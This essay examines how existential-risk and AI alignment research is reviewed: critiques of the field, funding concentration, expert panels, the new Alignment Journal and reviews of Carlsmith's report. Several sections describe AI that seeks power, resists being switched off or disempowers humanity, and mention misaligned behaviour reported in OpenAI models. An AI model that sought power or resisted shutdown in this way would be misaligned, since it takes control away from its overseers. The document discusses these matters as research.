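Cremer and Kemp called the field's most influential outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to Bostrom's early papers. They thought it rested on three beliefs. The first, transhumanism, is that there is value in becoming more than human, perhaps by living far longer or as a digital mind. The second, total utilitarianism, is that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, no matter who has it or when they live. The third, strong longtermism, is that in at least some situations people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the distant future.

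Together these beliefs can produce enormous expected values. An outcome's expected value is its value multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves Earth. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives, more than the number of people alive today. With Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives, a reduction of 10⁻⁴⁸ would be worth as much, and no reviewer could distinguish a reduction that small from zero.

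Cremer and Kemp also objected to the definition of existential risk. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. The term means roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. By this definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would belong in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expected many people to find that odd.

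Such a definition makes estimates hard to review. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher gives extinction a 1% chance and permanent stagnation a 9% chance, and so reports an existential risk of 10%. A reader who accepts both figures but would be content with stagnation would put the risk at 1%. They disagree about how bad stagnation would be, which is a question of values that experts on pandemics or AI can't settle.

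Cremer and Kemp argued that few people share the techno-utopian outlook and that relying on it alone was risky, though they did not claim it was false. In one survey 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are only part of that group. A 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90% were men. That survey covered only the association's members, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that nobody knew how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas. They also accepted that someone can reject all three beliefs and still want to prevent extinction, but doubted that such a person would have to put the far future ahead of people alive today.

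Cremer and Kemp's complaints about method were closer to what a journal referee might raise. Disaster specialists commonly divide a risk into the hazard (what could do harm), exposure (who is in its way) and vulnerability (why it would hurt them). An estimate based only on the hazard might include the size of a volcanic eruption but leave out how much food people had stored. Cremer and Kemp thought the field had neglected this work. A 2018 paper that applied it to existential risk had 24 citations by May 2021, while Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 between them. They called the comparison imperfect, and the older papers had had more time to collect citations.

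"Democratising Risk" also raises concerns about how governments might use the field's conclusions. If a catastrophe would mean the loss of 10⁵⁸ lives, almost any measure against it can look justified, even a dangerous one.

"Democratising Risk" recommends studying how catastrophes could happen separately from the ethics of extinction, borrowing more from other kinds of risk assessment, bringing in people with different outlooks, and giving the public a larger part in policy recommendations. It also calls for surveys of what people hope for from the far future, and for deliberation in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it. Public participation would help more with value judgements, such as whether stagnation would be a catastrophe, than with technical errors, such as a wrong estimate of the chance that a laboratory leak kills a billion people.

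### How colleagues received the drafts

Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, described what happened before the paper was published. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and overlaps with the field's researchers and donors. The published version was the 28th. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, and Cremer and Kemp had sought out about half of them as likely sceptics. Many reviewers engaged with the arguments and improved them, while others accused the two of bad intentions or poor scholarship. Cremer wrote that some people tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending important funders. Cremer also wrote that senior scholars had said privately that researchers could lose their funding for criticising central figures in effective altruism. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators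 and mentors over the paper.

All of this is their testimony. Cremer did not name the people concerned or quote their messages, so outsiders cannot check what the reviewers said or why. Cremer did not report that any funder had threatened the authors or withdrawn a grant, and wrote that the two did not know whether the fears were warranted.

The funders replied publicly. Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism whose work the paper discusses, said he was sorry about what its authors had gone through and offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. A grantmaker whom others addressed as Nick wrote that such criticism would not count against anyone in his own decisions. A commenter answering for Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, also wanted to pay for critiques.

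These replies are good evidence of what some funders intended. They don't show that the fear was invented, because researchers have to decide whether to publish before they know how a funder will respond. The assurances also came after the paper was out, when any retaliation would have been conspicuous.

The complaint about an unequal burden of proof is harder to assess. Cremer and Kemp said that reviewers demanded far more support for their claims, including the case for democracy, than the field had demanded for its orthodox ideas. For example, they said the field had adopted differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. A fair test would give the same reviewers orthodox and critical papers of equal quality, but Cremer and Kemp had only their own experience. They also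 reported that a reviewer's identification with effective altruism was the best predictor of a hostile response. But they had little more than 20 reviewers, many of them picked as sceptics. Reviewers committed to effective altruism may have objected out of loyalty, or because they knew the best counter-arguments.

A commenter called Rubi thought "Democratising Risk" had largely earned its reception. Rubi wrote that it covered too many subjects and often cited one or two sources for a point instead of arguing for it. Cremer and Kemp had written that it was unclear why differential technological development would work better than banning a technology, and Rubi was surprised that none of their many reviewers had given them the argument for it. Rubi also complained that the paper never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. That is a real difficulty for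 the proposal, since the people with the most at stake in extinction cannot vote. These criticisms have no bearing on whether anyone tried to stop the paper's publication.

Rubi went further and argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. Several others objected that people should answer ideas rather than suppress them. One commenter asked whether it would be wrong for an animal-rights charity to prefer applicants who care about animals. Another replied that a funder can choose the subject and judge the quality of the work without requiring a particular conclusion. Guy, another commenter, doubted that funders could separate judgments of quality from preferences about conclusions in practice. If a funder judges quality informally, year after year, it may end up favouring researchers whose conclusions it shares.

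### When one funder supports everyone

According to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given the Future of Humanity Institute more than $14 million by December 2021. Its public database also showed grants of $196 million for work on potential risks from AI (not all of them existential), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks. A few technology billionaires also funded the field. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk, and Vitalik Buterin supported its $25 million programme on AI safety.

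Such concentration weakens review even if every funder, author and critic is honest. A funder naturally supports people whose judgement it respects, and those people tend to share some of its assumptions. If the same funder pays the author, the critic and the reviewer, all three may overlook the same thing.

Suppose a reader sees a 20% chance of a serious flaw in an argument. Each reviewer would miss such a flaw 70% of the time, about the rate in the *BMJ* trial, and would never report a flaw that isn't there. After five clean reports from independent reviewers, the reader's estimate should be

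0.2 × 0.7⁵ / (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 4%

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that any flaw lies in an assumption all five reviewers share, so none of them would see it. The chance of five clean reports despite a flaw rises from 17% to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.17, or about 58%. The reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw then falls only to about 13%, even though nobody has lied or held anything back. Adding more reviewers with the same outlook could never bring it below 11%.

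Fear can lead reviewers who depend on a funder to soften a criticism, and authors to avoid a subject altogether, even if the funder doesn't want this or know about it. A reader who sees only approval cannot tell whether the reviewers found nothing wrong or kept quiet out of caution, so sincere praise becomes less convincing too. Shared funding doesn't always lead to praise, though. The reviewers Open Philanthropy chose were mostly unimpressed by MIRI.

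Defenders of the donors can reply that funding from more independent sources was seldom available. Few outsiders wanted to pay for research on human extinction, or to read a long draft about it carefully. The disease experts Manheim questioned did not want their names attached even to a discussion of the worst pandemics, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding qualified readers for MIRI's work. Without these donors, there would have been less research and fewer people who understood it well enough to criticise it.

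This is a good reason for researchers to have taken the money, but it doesn't make the resulting reviews independent. MacAskill's offer has the same limitation, since critics who accepted it would depend on the people they were criticising. Cremer proposed breaking up the large funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers and making funding decisions transparent. A smaller step would be for several funders to pay critics jointly and settle the fee before anyone knows the critics' conclusions.

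### How concentrated the research is

The literature was indeed tiny when many of these donors arrived. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and seven colleagues, including Kemp, found only about 10 documents from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. In July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and got 3,437 results.

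The team grouped the documents by "bibliographic coupling", which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less when more documents cite it, so a book cited by 100 documents in the collection adds 1/100 to the link between any two of them, and a book cited by only two adds 1/2. Software then sorted the linked documents into clusters. The team discarded documents with hardly any links and voted out irrelevant clusters, such as those that used "existential risk" to mean a patient's illness. They selected 1,105 documents for the review and described ten main clusters, on subjects including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security.

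Jehn and colleagues found that authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed about 60% of the publications, and that few authors worked outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 75% of authors were men, as were all ten of the most prolific. Many of the most prolific authors worked at four organisations: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), and the two institutes that employed Cremer and Kemp.

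A small group of authors wrote most of the documents in the clusters on food security and on the field's foundations, but the other clusters had no such group. The foundations cluster matters most here because it contains the definitions and general arguments that Cremer and Kemp criticised.

These figures support part of their case by showing that a few places produce much of the research. They do not show that its authors share a moral outlook, and the team did not measure who paid for the work or who reviewed it. The search also missed most of what researchers publish only on forums, which includes much technical work on AI safety. The team was studying its own field, since five of the nine authors worked at ALLFED or the Cambridge centre, and it used its own judgement to decide which clusters were relevant.

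### What open refereeing changed

The journal *Earth System Dynamics* posted *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* as a preprint in December 2024. It also published two anonymous referee reports, which outsiders can still read alongside the preprint.

The first referee approved of nearly everything but wanted more on how the field could improve its balance of gender, region and topic. The referee also noted that another team would probably not get exactly the same results, because the researchers had used their own judgement to interpret papers and develop the clusters. The second referee called the draft's claim that the focus on AI came from the field's origins potentially misleading. This referee said that the field's history goes back to fears of nuclear war, and that the 2002 paper in which Bostrom coined "existential risk" has only one paragraph on AI.

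Jehn and colleagues rewrote the passage. It now begins with nuclear war and acknowledges that Bostrom mentioned AI only in passing in 2002, though it still links the focus on AI to other early work in the field. They added a short history of post-war warnings that follows the referee's list of examples almost word for word. The second referee had also asked which works were most influential, not just who had written the most, so Jehn and colleagues added a paragraph on influence. They also expanded their advice on diversity and policy. The ten clusters and the main findings did not change, and the editor accepted the paper less than five months after receiving it.

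The exchange corrected a historical point and made the paper more complete, but it did not test the paper's central measurements. Neither referee asked for a new analysis or commented on the authors' ties to the organisations they were counting. The second referee had once thought of writing a similar review, so even an outside journal may have chosen a referee close to the field. But readers can compare the reports with the revised text and judge whether the authors answered the referees well, which they cannot do for the 27 earlier versions of *Democratising Risk*.

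### Expert panels as an alternative

In response to the first referee, Jehn and colleagues added a suggestion that the field learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. AI already has a report with some of the same features. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the report, under rules that the government said were inspired by bodies such as the IPCC. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), brings together existing research on risks at the frontier of AI, including loss of human control, and makes no policy recommendations.

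The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for its writing and review. The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Among the nominees listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Canada's is its chief science adviser and Brazil's is a university professor.

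More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to the advisory panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of civil society and industry. The 18 industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which know a great deal about the systems and have an obvious interest in how the report describes them. The writers were free to reject any comment.

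If panel members cannot agree, the chair decides. Members who still object after seeing a near-final version may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government wrote these rules for the first report, but its *International AI Safety Report* (2024), which it updated in July 2025 while the second report was in preparation, still describes the option of noting dissent. The 2026 edition has no appendix of dissenting views.

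The IPCC gives governments much more control over the final text:

| | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | The chair appoints them | Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and an elected bureau chooses among them |
| Governments' role | They nominate expert advisers | They nominate authors, comment on drafts and approve the summary |
| Final wording | The chair decides | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line; authors write the chapters |
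| Disagreement | The text describes scientific disputes, and panel members may add a dissent | The text describes scientific disputes, and governments negotiate the summary until they reach consensus |
| Review comments | The report names the reviewers | The IPCC publishes the comments and the authors' replies |

Line-by-line approval is slow, and a few governments can hold out for weaker wording, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown it later. The AI report is quicker to produce and harder for governments to dilute, but they can refuse to endorse it. The United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to back the final version, Bengio said. It is unclear whether the objection was scientific. A few weeks later, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in India that his country "totally" rejected global governance of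 AI, according to Mint's *US totally rejects global AI governance*.

The AI report meets some of Cremer and Kemp's demands. Its secretariat comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and Bengio's institute in Quebec, not from the field's main donors. China, India, Kenya and Rwanda are among the countries with nominees on the panel. The contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are known for doubting forecasts of AI catastrophe. But most of the writers work in North America or Europe, some at organisations close to the existential-risk field, and the government nominees are experts rather than a sample of the public. The choice of topics also involves values. The 2026 edition left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, to focus on risks from the most advanced systems.

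Unlike a referee, the panel summarises a whole literature, some of it not peer-reviewed, and does not check one organisation's argument step by step. A funder could learn from its summary what researchers know about loss of control, but not whether MIRI's estimate of extinction risk is sound.

A proposal for a separate UN panel would have given governments a role between these two models. In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested letting an advisory council amend the report if two-thirds of its members approved each change. No single government could then block a sentence, but a large enough group could overrule the scientists on a matter of fact.

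The UN General Assembly appointed that panel's 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. The panel, with Bengio as one of its two co-chairs, released its preliminary report in July, Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio said then that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Because he leads both bodies, agreement between their reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between panels with separate leaders.

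## Building peer review for AI alignment research

A panel that summarises research relies on others to check the individual papers. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, that checking has been patchy. Researchers have put much of their work on forums, preprint servers and company websites, where no referee has to approve it. In 2026 a group of them opened a journal to provide the missing peer review.

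### Why so much of the research is on forums

One attempt to collect the field's writing gathered about 6,000 items. They included 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, an online forum for researchers, and 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites. Only 707, about 12%, were full-length papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers without journal review. The count exaggerates the forums' share of the research, since a post can be a few paragraphs long. Some arXiv papers later pass peer review at a conference.

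The Alignment Forum's founders chose an online forum because they thought it could review work faster and more thoroughly than a conference or journal. In 2018 they wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into one of those instead, according to the EA Forum (2022).

AI companies also publish quickly. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduced a blog for alignment work that is too early, narrow or fast-moving for a full paper. In September 2026 the company released six reports of misaligned behaviour in its own models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, it said it would now publish such reports even before it could fully explain the behaviour. Waiting for referees would delay a warning that other developers might need. But the company chooses what to disclose, and outsiders usually can't repeat a test on a model that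 is still in training.

Some alignment research had no suitable venue for peer review. The founders of the new Alignment Journal wrote in April 2026 that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the field's problems. They thought machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in AI capabilities and relied on rushed, poorly motivated reviewers. The founders had an interest in criticizing the alternatives to their journal, but Open Philanthropy had also struggled to find qualified referees for MIRI's work.

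### Ahmed and colleagues on the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues took a less favourable view of how the field works in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a community's way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. They analysed four parts of AI safety's culture: online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

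Ahmed and colleagues argued that these activities both build the community and produce its knowledge, and that each strengthens the other. A newcomer might read the case for AI risk on a forum, get careers advice from people who accept it, and win a prize for developing it further. The newcomer's research then becomes reading for the next newcomer. Nobody in this process has much reason to question the starting assumption. They also argued that the community fuses moral convictions with factual claims, and that its members carry both into companies, universities and policy organisations.

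This kind of analysis can explain how a mistaken belief might spread unchecked, but it can't establish that any particular belief is mistaken, because the same four activities would spread a true one equally well. Other sciences also recruit students and award prizes. It is more useful to ask whether someone outside the community can examine the work and reject it. A journal run by and for the community makes this possible only if it finds referees outside the community.

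### Forum review and journal review

The main arguments for open discussion are that it is faster and lets more people take part. Anyone can answer a forum post within hours, including specialists no editor would have thought to ask, and everyone can read the answer. A journal may take months, and its referees' objections often stay private.

The weakness of forums is that nobody is responsible for reading a particular post. The Alignment Journal's founders accept that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny, but say that all except the most popular often get no deep expert review. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a journal sends every paper to two referees, each with a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is

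1 − 0.7² = 51%

Suppose a popular forum post gets 20 careful readers and an ordinary post gets one, and each reader has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw. The chance that someone finds the flaw is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, for the popular post and 10% for the ordinary one. If one post in ten is popular, the forum catches about 18% of serious flaws overall. With these numbers, the forum does better on popular posts and much worse on the rest.

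Both figures are based on the assumption that readers judge papers independently. That is doubtful on a forum whose members have read the same earlier posts, and at a journal that recruits from that forum. A fair comparison would involve planting the same errors in papers sent to each, as the *BMJ* did with its referees.

A junior researcher may hesitate to criticise a prominent one on a forum, particularly in a field with few employers and funders. An anonymous referee can speak more freely, but can also be lazy or unfair without anyone finding out.

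A researcher can also combine the two kinds of review by posting a preprint, answering objections on a forum, and then sending the improved version to a journal.

### What the Alignment Journal accepts

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal opened to all authors on 22 October 2026. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run its operations, and eight senior editors have authority over scholarly decisions. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to lead the review of each paper.

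The Alignment Journal's editors want theory, or experiments that test a theory. Under its statement of scope, a paper's main claim should still matter if the reader forgets the particular model or dataset used to support it. The claim could be a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They also ask for more negative results, such as refutations of published work and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain.

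Each paper has to meet three criteria. Its claims must be correct, it must improve understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The first criterion usefully requires authors to give each caveat the prominence its seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. Beard and colleagues had complained that many researchers who estimated existential risk left out their uncertainty altogether.

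The journal's scope would suit the kind of mathematics MIRI used to produce, but it excludes much of what the public hears about AI risk. Editors will reject, without sending them to referees, papers that test a model's abilities or tendencies but offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. They are unlikely to review papers on governance for now. An essay arguing that extinction has a 50% chance would need a strong technical or conceptual contribution to reach referees. The journal can therefore check some of the reasoning behind warnings about AI, but it will seldom review the probability attached to them.

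### Recruiting and paying the referees

The editors list papers under review on the journal's website, and any researcher can volunteer to referee one. Volunteers are likely to be interested in the paper, which should make them read it closely. They may also be the author's friends or rivals, so the editor has to check their motives as well as their expertise. Authors can suggest referees too, but the April plan was for editors to invite at most one of an author's suggestions. Editors also use language models to search for candidates, partly hoping to find people in neighbouring fields who have no ties to the authors.

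Referees receive money, which is unusual for a journal. The Alignment Journal published a possible scale in April, which amounts to

payment = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 if the referee writes the public summary

Here q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, and "early" means before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early by the referee who also wrote the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders thought an average of about $3,000 a paper was reasonable compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimated a typical research paper costs to produce in the United States.

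On this scale, a referee who spends an extra week on a 20-page paper loses $100, but gains $500 if the editor then rates the review excellent. That balance is sensible if the editor can recognise an excellent review, but a long, confident report that overlooks a broken proof may look excellent too. The founders also saw a risk that editors could overpay their friends and that referees might suspect favourable reviews earn more. Some government employees and foreign students cannot take the money, so the founders planned to let referees donate it to charity.

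The founders had tried payment on a smaller scale for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, where they offered up to $500 per referee. The first reports arrived promptly, but referees were slower to answer the authors' replies. The conference also had deadlines, so the founders could not tell how much the payment had sped up the reports.

### The public review summary

Each accepted paper will appear with a summary by one or more of its referees, covering its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Referees are anonymous during the review, but the April plan was to publish their names by default after acceptance.

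An ODYSSEY paper by Demski, a researcher MIRI used to sponsor, is a good example. It asks when an agent that follows "updateless decision theory", a theory of rational choice, would not want to change how it makes decisions. The referee, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, explained that, according to one theorem, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers such a change in certain "fair" problems. Another theorem gives conditions under which that trust is justified. Herrmann also warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic". A donor or a researcher from another field can learn far more from these comments than from acceptance alone.

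Authors don't have to endorse the summary. If they object to it and cannot persuade the referee or the editors to change it, they can withdraw the paper, in which case the journal publishes neither. This gives referees a reason to soften their wording and keeps readers from seeing the summaries that authors found most damaging. The journal also does not plan to publish reviews of rejected papers. Open Philanthropy told readers more about unsuccessful work when it released its reviews of MIRI, including the harsh ones.

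### AI as a referee

Alignment researchers already use AI heavily, and the Alignment Journal intends to let authors and referees use it while holding them responsible for what they submit. Its editors are working on an AI check for new submissions that would flag errors an editor can quickly confirm. They may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper for roughly $30 to $50. Referees would see this report only after submitting their own, so that it does not steer them all towards the same points.

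Larger venues have tested AI reviews. The AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions one review labelled as AI-generated, without a score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality. One of the widest gaps was in finding technical errors. Among reviewers, 46.6% said the AI had caught problems people would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed things people would notice. It was weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important. The reviews cost less than $1 a paper, and models have improved since.

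In 2025, the ICLR conference used AI to comment privately on more than 20,000 human reviews, pointing out vague remarks and questions that the paper already answered. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. Judges who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

These results suggest that AI is most useful for checking proofs and calculations. An alignment journal would also have to decide whether a correct theorem is relevant to real danger, which is harder and closer to the judgements of importance that the AAAI reviews handled badly. A paper's referees might also all consult the same model and miss the same errors.

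### Conflicts of interest and complaints

In April the Alignment Journal had not yet decided its policy on conflicts of interest. When it later announced its editors and rules, it included a procedure for complaints but no rule on when an editor must step aside from a paper. Authors can appeal to the full board of senior editors. A member of the seven-person advisory board can act as ombudsman and hear complaints against senior or managing editors. Advisers have some distance from the decisions because they do not normally handle papers, but they are still part of the journal.

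A clear rule would matter in such a small field. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Tsimerman, an adviser, works on safety at OpenAI. Vanessa Kosoy, another senior editor, was once a research associate at MIRI. These ties don't show bias, and a board without them would probably know less about the subject. Other members work further from AI alignment, such as Andrew Saxe, who works on theoretical neuroscience.

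Most of the journal's first-year money comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. A smaller supporter is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also gave MIRI matching money in 2025. The journal therefore depends partly on donors who also fund the research it may review. Cremer and Kemp raised the same problem about the wider field.

### The first submissions

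In late October 2026 the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published.

| Paper | Subject | Referees found |
|---|---|---|
| *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* | When a panel of imperfect AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions | 0 of 2 |
| *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* | When pursuing an inexact version of human values leads to catastrophe | 0 of 2 |
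| *General Agents Contain World Models* | Whether a broadly capable agent must have a model of its surroundings | 1 of 2 |
| *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* | Weaknesses of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI | 2 of 3 |

The journal had only just opened to everyone, so the six empty places say little about how hard it will be to recruit referees.

The first paper shows what the referees could settle. An AI proposes an action, and each AI on a panel approves it if the action would serve that reviewer's own goals at least as well as a safe default. The action goes ahead if no more than k reviewers object. The main theorem gives the condition for this to be safe. After the removal of any k reviewers, it must be possible to write the human's gain from the action, U, in terms of the remaining reviewers' gains:

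U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + r

Each uᵢ is one reviewer's gain, and the weights aᵢ and the remainder r are never negative. The condition is enough because, if at most k reviewers object, removing them leaves only reviewers who approved. Each remaining uᵢ is then zero or more, so U is too, and the human does no worse than under the default, even if no reviewer shares the human's goals.

A referee can check that proof and the harder proof that no weaker condition would do. But people who want to use the result must know the AI reviewers' goals, and finding those out is a large part of the alignment problem. The paper also includes experiments with existing models, which a referee could assess. The referee's summary would be a good place to say how far those experiments support using the rule with more capable systems.

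### Review without a journal, and grants before the results

The Unjournal (2026) commissions experts to evaluate research that is already online and publishes their evaluations, but not the research itself. Authors can therefore still send the work to a journal, whereas the Alignment Journal requires that a paper it publishes appear in no other journal or conference. Authors also can't remove an evaluation they dislike by withdrawing a submission.

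The Unjournal has mainly covered economics and policy. In April 2026 its team discussed creating a faster track for AI governance, and whether it could also cover technical safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal. One candidate for evaluation was an October 2025 forum post by Toby Ord, who had earlier helped devise the formula for flawed safety arguments. Ord inferred from companies' partly redacted charts that a leading method of training AI was close to its useful limit. A themed week on the EA Forum brought the post more readers in February 2026, but in April the team was still considering whether to have it formally evaluated.

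Advisers suggested ways to speed up peer review. Lorenzo Pacchiardi proposed booking reviewers before choosing the papers and asking them to spend only an hour on the most important step, according to notes by the Unjournal. David Manheim suggested quick reviews of company documents that journals do not normally consider, such as the technical reports that accompany new models. An hour is enough to find a bad inference from a chart, but not to check a long proof or discover what a company left out.

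The Unjournal has also compared its human evaluations with AI ones. The Alignment Journal reported that in 33 to 45 pairs, ratings by the strongest models The Unjournal tested agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with one another. The sample is small and the margins of error are wide. The Unjournal encourages reviewers to use AI for checks that would take too long by hand, but discourages them from using it to decide the overall rating.

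The UK government's AI Security Institute supports alignment research at an earlier stage. Its Alignment Project has £27 million in total and has announced 60 grants, so the average grant can't be more than £450,000. Judges choose among competing proposals before there are any results to check. They can reject a plan that is badly designed or irrelevant to safety, and save years of wasted work, but they can't know whether a theorem will turn out to be true, so the finished paper still needs review. The people involved overlap here too. Geoffrey Irving, who advises the Alignment Journal, used to be the institute's chief scientist.

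### Too many papers for the reviewers

All these schemes compete for the time of a small number of experts, while authors are producing more papers. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. That allows 24 a year, more than most researchers write without help, so the limit will affect people who write quickly with AI and groups in which one person submits everyone's papers.

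The monthly limit also affects the Alignment Journal, because every paper submitted to it must already be on a recognised preprint server. An author who has reached the limit can wait or let a co-author submit the preprint. The journal also accepts preprints from four other servers, including PhilPapers for philosophy and ECCC for computational complexity, but many machine learning papers would not fit any of them. It makes exceptions for types of paper that a server does not take, but had not announced one for authors who reach a monthly limit.

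The limit gives researchers a reason to combine small results into fuller papers, which would help referees. But they could also go back to posting small results on forums and company blogs, where the work may get no expert review.

Journals are also limiting submissions. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced annual quotas for authors in June 2026, and in July it began a trial in which every submission gets one AI review limited to soundness, according to its blog. One of its editors-in-chief then chose ten papers that were heading for rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

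## Carlsmith's report and AI 2027: invited reviewers and public critics

The Alignment Journal's editors will rarely send a paper out for review if its main claim is a probability of catastrophe, so most such estimates still appear as grey literature. Two of the best known were checked in very different ways. Joseph Carlsmith wrote a report in 2021 for his employer, Open Philanthropy, which invited reviews and published them with the reviewers' own probabilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, had drawn almost a million visitors to its website before a blogger criticized its forecasting code in detail.

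### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examined one route to disaster, in which people build AI systems with the wrong goals and the systems take power to achieve them. The idea behind this is "instrumental convergence", which holds that agents with very different goals may all have a reason to seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. An AI with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of winning at chess could both benefit from more computers, and both would do worse if someone switched them off.

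Carlsmith was concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He split the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

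1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
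6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The chance that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The fifth figure is therefore the chance that humanity loses power, given that misaligned AI has already done damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

Carlsmith cautioned readers against relying heavily on his numbers. His overall estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, it ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also warned that the people he talked to most were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but he did not mention the reviews in it.

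A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that an author can also lower an estimate by defining the risk narrowly. Carlsmith's figure leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives dangerous power to people, and he said it would be higher for a date later than 2070.

### The invited reviews

Open Philanthropy sent its reviewers a standard form. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) is one completed copy. In the instructions, Open Philanthropy asked for short answers, which it planned to share with Carlsmith so that he could improve the next version, and said that reviewers could send anything more delicate in a private email. Thirteen people wrote reviews, and all but one, an academic economist, agreed to publication in this form. Carlsmith added replies to some of the reviews.

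| Reviewer | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 | One of the main points |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | The report needs a better argument that AI would seek power |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Below 0.001% | Human misuse of AI might prompt society to correct problems |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | It may be easy to select for AI that doesn't seek power |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | People could correct failures unless AI improved very suddenly |
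| David Wallace | 2% | Building such AI may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Early accidents would lead people to fix the problem |
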